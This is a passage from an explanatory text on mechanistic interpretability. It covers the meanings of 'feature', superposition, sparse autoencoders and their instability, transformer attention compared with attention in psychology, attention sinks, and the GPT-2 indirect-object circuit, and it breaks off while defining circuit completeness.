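The name of a detector also depends on which stimuli researchers happen to test. According to Scientific American, Hubel and Wiesel showed cats many kinds of pictures, including their own faces and photographs of glamorous models, before the edge of a slide led them to cells that respond most strongly to particular angles.

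For these physiologists, a feature was something in the scene, and the cell was its detector. Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both.

### Five meanings of the word

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from the philosophy of mind to clarify the term "feature". The content of a representation is what it is about, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and the vehicle is whatever carries that content inside the system. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) uses "feature" for content, defining features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode.

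Most other definitions are about vehicles, but they differ on which vehicle. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a feature would ideally correspond to a single unit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), it is a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a sparse autoencoder unit, which amounts to an entry in a learned dictionary of directions. Researchers who draw circuits often use it for a node in the diagram.

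These differences can make the same sentence true or false. Take the layer from the previous section, whose two units store fur along the direction (1, 1) and metal along (1, −1). Suppose a dictionary trained on this layer has the entries "cat", "dog" and "car", the network's task is to find cars, and later layers read only the amount of metal. Does the layer have a feature for fur?

| Meaning of "feature" | What "this layer has a feature for fur" asserts | True here? |
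|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | The layer's activations vary with how furry the picture is | Yes |
| Unit | One unit responds to fur and to nothing else | No, both units respond to fur and to metal |
| Direction | Some weighted combination of the units gives the amount of fur | Yes, half the sum of the two activations |
| Dictionary element | The learned dictionary has an entry for fur | No |
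| Circuit node | Fur, as this layer stores it, contributes to the network's answer | No |

Even people who use "feature" to mean a direction can disagree about what qualifies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept as well as predictive of it. The fur direction fails that standard because nothing later in the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace as a feature (a line, a plane or something larger within the activation space) and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. That's a good convention, but under it, a report that someone has found a feature doesn't show that the subspace means anything.

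### More features than units

Researchers moved from units to directions partly because a layer can hold many more directions than it has units. An example with two units and three features is enough to show how superposition (storing more features than units) works and what its drawbacks are.

Give the three features directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the layer's activations are h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃. A later layer can read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −½ (the cosine of 120 degrees) with either of the others.

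| Features active at strength 1 | Activations h | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Readout after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| The first and second | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the readout is perfect. With two equally active, it picks out the right features but at half their strength. It does worse if the strengths are unequal. With the first feature at 0.4 and the second at 1, the readouts are 0 and 0.8, so the first feature is lost. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and the layer's state is the same as if none were active. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

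Interference is less of a problem in large layers. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair interferes only slightly. Barez and colleagues state the superposition hypothesis as the claim that a model encodes many more features than its activations have dimensions, along almost perpendicular directions.

They also stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features (Lecomte et al., 2024), so they don't establish superposition, though people often cite them as evidence for it. Extracting interpretable directions from a model doesn't establish it either, since the same methods can also find such directions where there is no superposition.

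### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features this way, recovering them is a problem that vision scientists have already worked on. In 1996, Olshausen and Field applied Barlow's idea of a few active cells to photographs of natural scenes. They looked for a set of patterns from which any small patch of a photograph could be approximately reproduced by adding a few together. The resulting patterns were mostly short edges at various angles, much like the receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, although the program used no information about cells. This method is called sparse coding, and the set of patterns is called a dictionary.

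The three directions above show why we need to assume that few patterns are active. Because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the activations (½, √3/2) could have come from strengths of 1, 1 and 0, or 2, 2 and 1, or more generally 1 + t, 1 + t and t for any positive t. We can't determine which from the activations alone. Sparse coding picks the strengths with the smallest total, 1, 1 and 0, and so recovers the strengths that the simple readout had halved.

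Classical sparse coding runs a new search for every input, which would be too slow for the activations of a language model. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a small network. An encoder computes a strength zᵢ for each of m dictionary elements, usually many more than the layer has units. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the elements' directions dᵢ. With W and b for the encoder's weights and biases, and c for a constant vector:

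z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise, on average over a large body of text:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty uses the sum of the strengths because the more natural choice, the number of active elements, doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Using the sum means that training has to hold each direction at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double every direction, reducing the penalty without changing the reconstruction. It also makes the strengths too small. If h is exactly d₁, the loss at strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, an element that should have a strength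 of 1 gets 0.9. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping only the k largest strengths and dropping the penalty.

The penalty assumes that few of the things worth describing in the world are present at any one time. This is plausible for subject matter, since few sentences are about both rugby and chemistry, but less plausible for properties that every sentence has to some degree, such as formality. The reconstruction formula assumes that the network stores features by adding fixed directions together, each with a strength that is never negative.

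Even if all of this holds, the dictionary with the lowest sparsity penalty may not be the one the network computes with. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six elements are enough to describe every combination, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary could have nine elements, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Suppose that blue and square have directions of length 1 at right angles. Describing a blue square as blue plus square incurs a penalty of λ × 2. A single element pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, so the penalty is about λ × 1.41. If the dictionary is large enough, training will therefore favour the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape entirely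 separately.

### Are features waiting to be discovered?

The frog's bug detector existed before Lettvin and colleagues found it, and a second team with other electrodes would have found the same fibres. People who hear that researchers have discovered a feature in a language model will tend to assume something similar. Leask and colleagues define a "canonical" set of features as unique, complete, and atomic, meaning that its members don't break down into smaller ones. Some researchers had conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain such a set.

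Dictionaries of different sizes contain different elements. In one well-known case, an element for base64 (a way of writing computer data as text) split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits, and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 elements, on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and moved elements from one dictionary to another. Some elements of the larger dictionaries were finer versions of elements in the smaller ones. Others were new and improved the smaller dictionaries' reconstructions when added, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 elements in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

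The elements of large sparse autoencoder dictionaries are not atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to test whether they were sums of a few simpler directions. An element for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right element out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the elements of smaller dictionaries. But they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the larger dictionary's directions, so the parts listed above leave out much of the Einstein element. These results do not rule out a canonical set of features, and Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether one exists. Their evidence suggests that training larger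 dictionaries will not find one.

Absorption is a worse problem for anyone who wants to use an element as a detector. Barez and colleagues describe an element for words beginning with S that stays inactive on the word "short". A separate element for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Since "short" always begins with S, that element can represent both facts, and training favors activating one element over two. The first element's label fits nearly every example a person would look at, so it is easy to overlook that the element misses some words beginning with S.

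Adding more elements can't always repair such gaps. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when some group of elements is active together on exactly that set. In a sparse autoencoder with ReLU, each element is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several are active at once is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the activations for dogs lie in the middle of those for other animals, any such region that includes all the other animals also includes the dogs. In that case, this kind of dictionary can't isolate "animals other than dogs" however large it is, even though people find the idea easy.

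The elements a sparse autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the random starting weights. They counted an element as reappearing in another dictionary if some direction there was within about 45 degrees of it. Two random directions in a space this large are almost never that close. About 52% of the elements reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Far more training, up to 10 billion tokens, reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

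The stable elements matter more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable elements for every stable one, because the unstable ones are active less often, and this still did much less damage to both. The unstable elements were also shallower. Word fragments appeared in the automatic descriptions of 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

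Together, the unstable elements lay in a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones did, and it was much the same part in every dictionary, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each autoencoder divides up this shared region in its own way. To check that this could happen, they used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost every time. They recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time, although they did recover the plane itself better than chance.

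This is a good explanation, but it is imprecise for the real model. The unstable elements still effectively spanned 59–65% of the available dimensions (against about 80% for the stable ones), and agreement about a region that large isn't very informative. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable elements may have other causes. The training method also matters. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder with the penalty given above, only 0.3% of the elements were unstable, at a similar number of active elements. That autoencoder also reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89%. So how many of a model's "features" are reproducible depends partly on how the autoencoder is trained, and not only on the model.

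Some things that a model represents may not be directions. Engels and colleagues (2024) found a group of dictionary elements in GPT-2 that together arranged the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, moving forward three days from any day is a rotation by three-sevenths of a turn. No single direction captures this rotation. For example, Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62 along the direction that points to Monday, because they are equally far from Monday. A dictionary can cover the circle with seven elements or with twenty, and there is no reason based on the circle to prefer either number. Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, the whole plane containing the circle could count as one feature, which seems more accurate.

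Barez and colleagues conclude that treating features as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Many results support it. Simple classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour. But in the dictionaries researchers have now, features don't seem to form a fixed list that a good enough instrument would find.

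### Useful without being unique

Perhaps it was a mistake to expect a network to have one true decomposition. Williams and colleagues see no reason why it should, and point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the true division of living things. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

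This is a good answer to feature splitting, since a coarse description and a fine one can both be right, but a much weaker answer to absorption. The element that misses "short" is a faulty detector of words beginning with S, not a description of the network at another level. Instability isn't a difference of level either, because the 96 dictionaries had the same size and purpose. A pluralist can accept several of them, but then a claim about one element needs to be checked in more than one dictionary.

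If usefulness is the standard, the results so far are mixed. Barez and colleagues judge sparse autoencoders best suited to exploration, when researchers don't yet know what a model represents. For a concept chosen in advance, they recommend supervised methods, such as a classifier trained on labelled examples, because these are more direct. They also report that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. Results from Arora and colleagues show that plain units are a serious alternative to dictionary elements.

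Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the elements of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the elements that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary and remained competitive on a standard set of tests. Users can therefore remove much of the arbitrariness by training several dictionaries to obtain one.

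Neuroscientists now use sparse autoencoders too. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a kind that breaks down the activity of biological neurons, including dopamine neurons, whose responses mix how valuable a stimulus is with how noticeable it is. The method separates these two components, but Ba asks, as interpretability researchers do, whether the components it finds are the ground truth. A researcher can study how dopamine neurons respond to value without settling that question, as long as the component behaves as expected in new experiments.

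Researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. The finding is useful and is evidence that the direction affects refusal. But Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified, so removing this direction may not remove everything in the model that produces refusals.

### Cells with two features

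Neuroscientists have been revising the classic picture of a detector, in which a cell is almost silent until its preferred pattern appears. In 2026, researchers studying the visual cortex of macaques reported that many cells instead fire at a steady baseline rate, which one kind of pattern raises and a different kind lowers.

They recorded from 453 cells in the first visual area of the cortex, V1, and 394 in an intermediate area, V4, while the monkeys looked at thousands of photographs. They then trained artificial networks to predict each cell's responses, kept the 648 cells that the networks predicted well, and ran 1.2 million photographs through the simulated cells. About three-quarters of these cells had graded responses rather than reacting strongly to just a few pictures. For cells with graded responses, the pictures that most suppressed activity resembled one another about as closely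 as the pictures that most excited it. The suppressing pattern wasn't simply the opposite of the exciting one, and often had no obvious relation to it. The same held in mice.

In V4, a picture's similarity to the two extremes explained 23% of the variation in the graded cells' predicted activity, compared with only 4% when the researchers replaced the extremes with random pictures. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, and most of the evidence comes from simulated cells. But recordings support the basic finding. Among photographs the networks had not been trained on, the one with the lowest predicted response usually pushed a graded cell's activity below its baseline.

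The firing rate of such a cell marks a position between two patterns, so asking what the cell detects covers only half of what it does. Sparse autoencoders are built on the older view, in which a unit detects a feature, because an element's strength can be zero or positive but never negative. If a layer in a language model contained a scale between two patterns, the autoencoder's dictionary would need one element for each end. Their labels might make them look like unrelated features, and only comparing their directions, which would be opposite, would show that they belong to the same scale.

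## Is attention in a transformer like attention in a mind?

Units and learned directions describe what a language model represents at one position in a text, while attention layers move information from one position to another. Someone who hears that a model "attends to" the word "waste" in a film review will probably conclude that the word explains the model's verdict. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the attention layers compute.

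### The operation, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version of attention that transformers use. An attention layer has several heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different learned weights. At every position, a head multiplies the current vector by each of three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head then takes three steps.

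1. It scores each position j by the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ))
3. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights: outputᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

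The layer divides by √d because dot products tend to be larger for vectors with more dimensions, and very large scores would shrink softmax's gradients almost to zero, which would hinder training. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the layer gives later ones a weight of zero.

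Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and value vectors of length 0.1, 1 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the attention weights.

| Token | Score | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
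| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

A picture of the weights would show this head attending mostly to the first token, which contributes least to the output.

This happens in real models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, examined BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found large weights on punctuation and on a separator token that marks the end of a passage. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applied to, the contributions of these tokens were generally small. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller. BERT therefore plays down common words in a way that a map of the weights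 can't show. (Length is only a rough guide too, since two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel.)

### What the name meant in 2014

The term "attention" entered machine translation with Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Neural translation systems at the time used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time while updating a running state. One network compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a second, the decoder, produced the translation from it. These systems translated long sentences poorly. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept a vector for every source word and had the decoder compute a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. Among systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the score on a standard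 measure of translation quality from 17.8 to 26.8.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) mostly described its method as a soft search or a soft alignment, and used "attention" to give an intuition for what the decoder was doing. The weights were easy to check, because people know which words in a translation correspond. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the large weights fell on the English words in reverse order, matching the French word order. A year later, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) used the word for selective focus on parts of the source sentence.

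The comparison with a mind was reasonable for that system because the decoder's current state determined what passed through a bottleneck. Vaswani and colleagues then dropped the recurrent networks and applied the operation within a single text, with every position drawing on the others. They called this self-attention, keeping the word "attention" although it now referred to something very different.

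### Attention in people and other animals

Psychologists use "attention" to mean several things. In *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, Lindsay (2020) identifies a common core, "the flexible control of limited computational resources", but also cites a 2019 article titled "No one knows what attention is".

In its most general sense, attention is alertness, which varies with sleep, drugs and stress. People do best on difficult tasks when they are moderately alert. In a typical experiment on selective attention, a person stares at the centre of a screen while a cue indicates where a faint pattern is likely to appear. People judge the pattern better when the cue is right than when it is wrong, even though their eyes haven't moved. In single-cell recordings, neurons commonly fire 20–30% faster when the cue points to their receptive field. Goals can direct selective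 attention, as when someone searches a display for a blue X, but a conspicuous object such as a lone green O can capture attention anyway.

| Property of psychological attention | Does the transformer operation have it? |
|---|---|
| Selection that changes with the situation | Yes, the model computes the weights afresh for each text |
| Competition between stimuli | Within a head, because the weights add up to 1; different heads don't compete |
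| Limited capacity, which makes selection necessary | No, the model computes a score for every permitted pair of positions and processes every token |
| Alertness | No, nothing corresponds to a general state of readiness |
| Control by goals | In part, since an instruction in the text can affect later queries |
| Capture by conspicuous stimuli | In part, since some keys score highly with many different queries |

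The most important difference is that human attention has limited capacity. A person who listens to one conversation at a party misses most of what is said in the others. In a transformer, a token that gets a small weight from one attention head still goes through the same feed-forward processing as any other token, and another head may give it a large weight at the same time. Ordinary self-attention doesn't save computation either, since the amount it needs grows with the square of the text's length.

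Lindsay considers self-attention less like biological attention than the 2014 version, because it lacks recurrence and has no obvious signal from the part of the system that will use the result. Lindsay suggests that the closest psychological process may be priming, in which people recognise "doctor" more quickly after "hospital". This fits the way a transformer revises the vector for "bat" when "baseball" came earlier. Lindsay's point about the signal applies less to current chatbots, which process the instruction and the material as one text. If a question follows a document, the queries at the question's positions can depend on the question's content.

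*From generative AI to the brain* (2025) suggests that attention driven by conspicuous stimuli could be a variant of self-attention with a smaller range, and that self-attention also involves something like working memory, since a transformer's context is a record of the past. An operation that resembles priming, salience and working memory is probably too general to model any one of them. Comparisons with people's eye movements during reading are also inconclusive. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) reports that agreement between gaze and model weights varies widely.

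Researchers can build a network that is closer to the biology. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) starts from the view that ordinary self-attention has no grounding in biology, and adds a memory that helps to set the attention weights. On a cued task like those given to monkeys, the network kept its priorities through a delay. Disturbing those weights changed its performance much as interfering with attention-related brain areas changes a monkey's. These results are evidence about the extended network, not about ordinary language models.

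### Do the weights explain the answer?

Vaswani and colleagues hoped that self-attention would make models more interpretable, and many researchers had already presented attention weights as explanations. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks with an attention layer on top.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to the word, and how much the output changed when the word was deleted. Agreement was weak. The rank correlation with sensitivity was about 0.37 on film reviews and around 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged, and often found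 them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", yet the network gave the same probability that the review was negative. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. When the notes did indicate diabetes, a few words were strong evidence of it, and changing the weights on them changed the output.

One problem is that a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into each position before the attention layer. A large weight on the position of "waste" therefore also applies to information from other words. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation for film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers have the same problem after their first attention layer.

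In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without training a model to produce the new ones. The rest of each network had learned to work with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and they proposed four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation.

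- **Equal weights.** They trained networks whose attention weights were all the same. On news articles the score (from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task can't reveal whether attention explains anything. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Random starts.** They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For notes without diabetes they varied a lot, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.
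- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original network.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole second network to match the original's outputs while using different weights. On film reviews it scored as well as the original, with weights close to as different as they could be. But when the simpler network borrowed those weights, it scored only 0.700, against 0.905 with the original ones.

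The last two tests are good evidence that trained weights contain information about which words matter. The fourth also confirms part of what Jain and Wallace said, since two networks can give nearly the same answers with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this and concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible account of a prediction or a faithful one, which describes what produced it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit them with showing that only causal intervention is sufficient, a stronger claim than Wiegreffe and Pinter made.

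The weights can't be a unique explanation, because different weights can produce the same output. Suppose three positions have single-number values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so later layers receive the same input either way. With values of 64 entries, the size that Vaswani and colleagues used, different weights with the same output exist whenever a head draws on at least 66 positions. Anyone defending the weights as an explanation therefore has to say which part of them affects the output. Naim and Asher (2024) try to do this in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. They isolate the effective part and argue that it has a causal role in predicting the output on tasks that depend on context.

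*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. That seems right for the general question, but a large weight alone doesn't establish that a word was responsible for a prediction. Kadem and Zheng describe how researchers have since used pictures of the weights to form hypotheses, then altered or removed heads to test them.

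### Large weights on empty tokens

The psychological reading fails most clearly with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the weight despite having little content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named them in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to save memory. When Llama-2-13B processed a book while storing keys and values for only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. With line breaks in place of those first four tokens, it was 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

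Their explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight must still go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later position can draw on it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeds 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were unusually short, as in the worked example. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with weights that didn't have to add up to 1, no sinks appeared.

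*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how a sink forms. A few early feed-forward layers give certain tokens enormous activations. The rescaling step before each attention layer then turns these tokens into nearly the same vector whatever the prompt, so their keys are nearly constant. The tokens become sinks in heads whose queries match those keys.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, asked what attention sinks are good for. One head in the model Gemma 7B puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the marker that opens the text. The marker has the shortest value vector, so when most of the weight is on it, the head adds almost nothing and is effectively off. Switching heads off also limits how much information mixes between positions. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a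 prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the marker.

Larger models have more of these heads. In Llama 3.1, the marker received, on average, at least 80% of the weight in 46% of the smallest model's heads and in 78% of the largest model's 16,128 heads. If these weights showed attention in the psychological sense, the most capable model in the family would also be the most distracted.

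Researchers still disagree about whether sinks do anything else. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the "off" reading with the view that the model stores information at the sink for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an argument of this second kind, that the sink encodes global information. In an ordinary language model, the first token can't encode information about the rest of the prompt, because it attends only to itself and its vector is the same whatever follows. Sinks elsewhere, such as those on uninformative image patches, could hold information about their surroundings.

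Softmax may not be the only cause of attention sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports sinks in Mamba, a design without softmax attention, although it derives the weights there from the model's equations. In transformers, some designers now add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the main reason for having a sink.

### Heads as operations that move information

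Kobayashi and colleagues rearranged the attention formula so that each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by a transformed vector. This separates which positions a head takes information from, which the queries and keys determine, from what information it takes, which the values and the output matrix determine. The word "attention" and pictures of the weights cover only which positions the information comes from.

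In a system that translated German into English, the attention weights alone did poorly at matching words to their translations. Kobayashi and colleagues matched them more accurately by also taking into account the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply.

The same separation of attention weights from values makes claims about heads easier to test. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 finding that some heads in BERT link words such as "her" and "lawyer" when both refer to the same person. Such a head copies something from the position of "lawyer" to the position of "her", but you can't tell from the weights whether it copies grammatical number, gender or profession, so they don't show that the head understands the pronoun. A researcher could find out what is copied by keeping the weights fixed and substituting the value vector from a different noun. To test whether the choice of position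 matters, the researcher could shift the weight to another word and leave the values unchanged.

This description also applies when several heads work together. One head adds information to the residual stream, and a later head can use it in its queries, keys or values. Researchers describe heads connected in this way as circuits. Kadem and Zheng report that researchers have suppressed toxic output by intervening on selected heads. They also warn that a head may have several functions, and that most of BERT's 144 heads made little difference when researchers removed them one at a time. As with single units, this may only mean that other heads compensated.

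## Is a circuit in a network one definite thing?

When interpretability researchers call a set of connected attention heads a circuit, they treat the model's computation as a graph. Each node is a part of the model, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one uses the earlier one's output. If the whole graph has nodes V and edges E, a circuit is a subgraph with nodes V_C ⊆ V and edges E_C ⊆ E that carries out some task. *Unboxing the Black Box* adds that a circuit must be minimal, meaning that every part of it is needed for the task.

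This definition doesn't specify what the nodes are. Olah and colleagues used features, while others have used whole attention heads or single units. Each choice gives a different graph of the same model.

An engineer draws the diagram of an electronic circuit before anyone builds it, and insulation keeps the current in the wires. In a transformer, each attention head can affect, through the residual stream, almost everything that comes later, so researchers have to decide which effects are small enough to leave out of a circuit.

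A neural circuit consists of cells joined by synapses, which are excitatory if they make the next cell more likely to fire and inhibitory if they make it less likely. In the spinal cord of a swimming lamprey, for example, inhibitory cells on each side silence the other side, so the left and right muscles contract alternately. A biological cell usually either excites or inhibits all its targets, while an artificial unit can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others. A transformer also recomputes its attention weights for every text, so the strength of the connection between two positions changes.

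Both comparisons suggest that a circuit has clear boundaries and a fixed function, that the same circuit will appear in other tasks or models, and that one diagram of it is correct. A well-studied example from a small language model gives some idea of how far these expectations hold.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A person could find it by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and saying the one left.

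GPT-2 small is good at this. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and if one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the model assigns the first token e^d times the probability of the second. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

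Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the answer. To test a head, they replaced its output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, let the change travel along only one route through the model, and measured how much the score difference fell. They first found the heads that affected the answer directly, then looked for the heads that affected those. The circuit they found contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

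| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first one and record where it was |
| Induction heads | Do the same job by a different route, using the information stored at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
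| Name mover heads | Look back at "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support the labels. Wang and colleagues tested whether the three name movers copy names in general by computing what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

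Other experiments examined what the duplicate token and induction heads pass on. Changing the signal about where "John" first appeared had at least 88% of the effect that disabling the S-inhibition heads had in reducing the score difference. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mostly pass on a pointer, roughly "ignore the fourth word", rather than the name itself, which few people would have guessed from the three-step method above.

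The induction heads show that a component's role in one task may not carry over to another. Researchers had named them for continuing repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" comes up again, they predict "B". In this circuit the heads still behave in a familiar way, but they help the model avoid a name.

### Where the circuit ends

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether they had included the right heads in their circuit. To run a circuit C by itself, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. F(C) is the average score difference that results, and F(M) is the same average for the whole model M.

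**Faithfulness** compares the two. The difference |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's 3.56.

That isn't enough, because a model might have two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which would do. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful. The test of **completeness** therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, and compares what is left:

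incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

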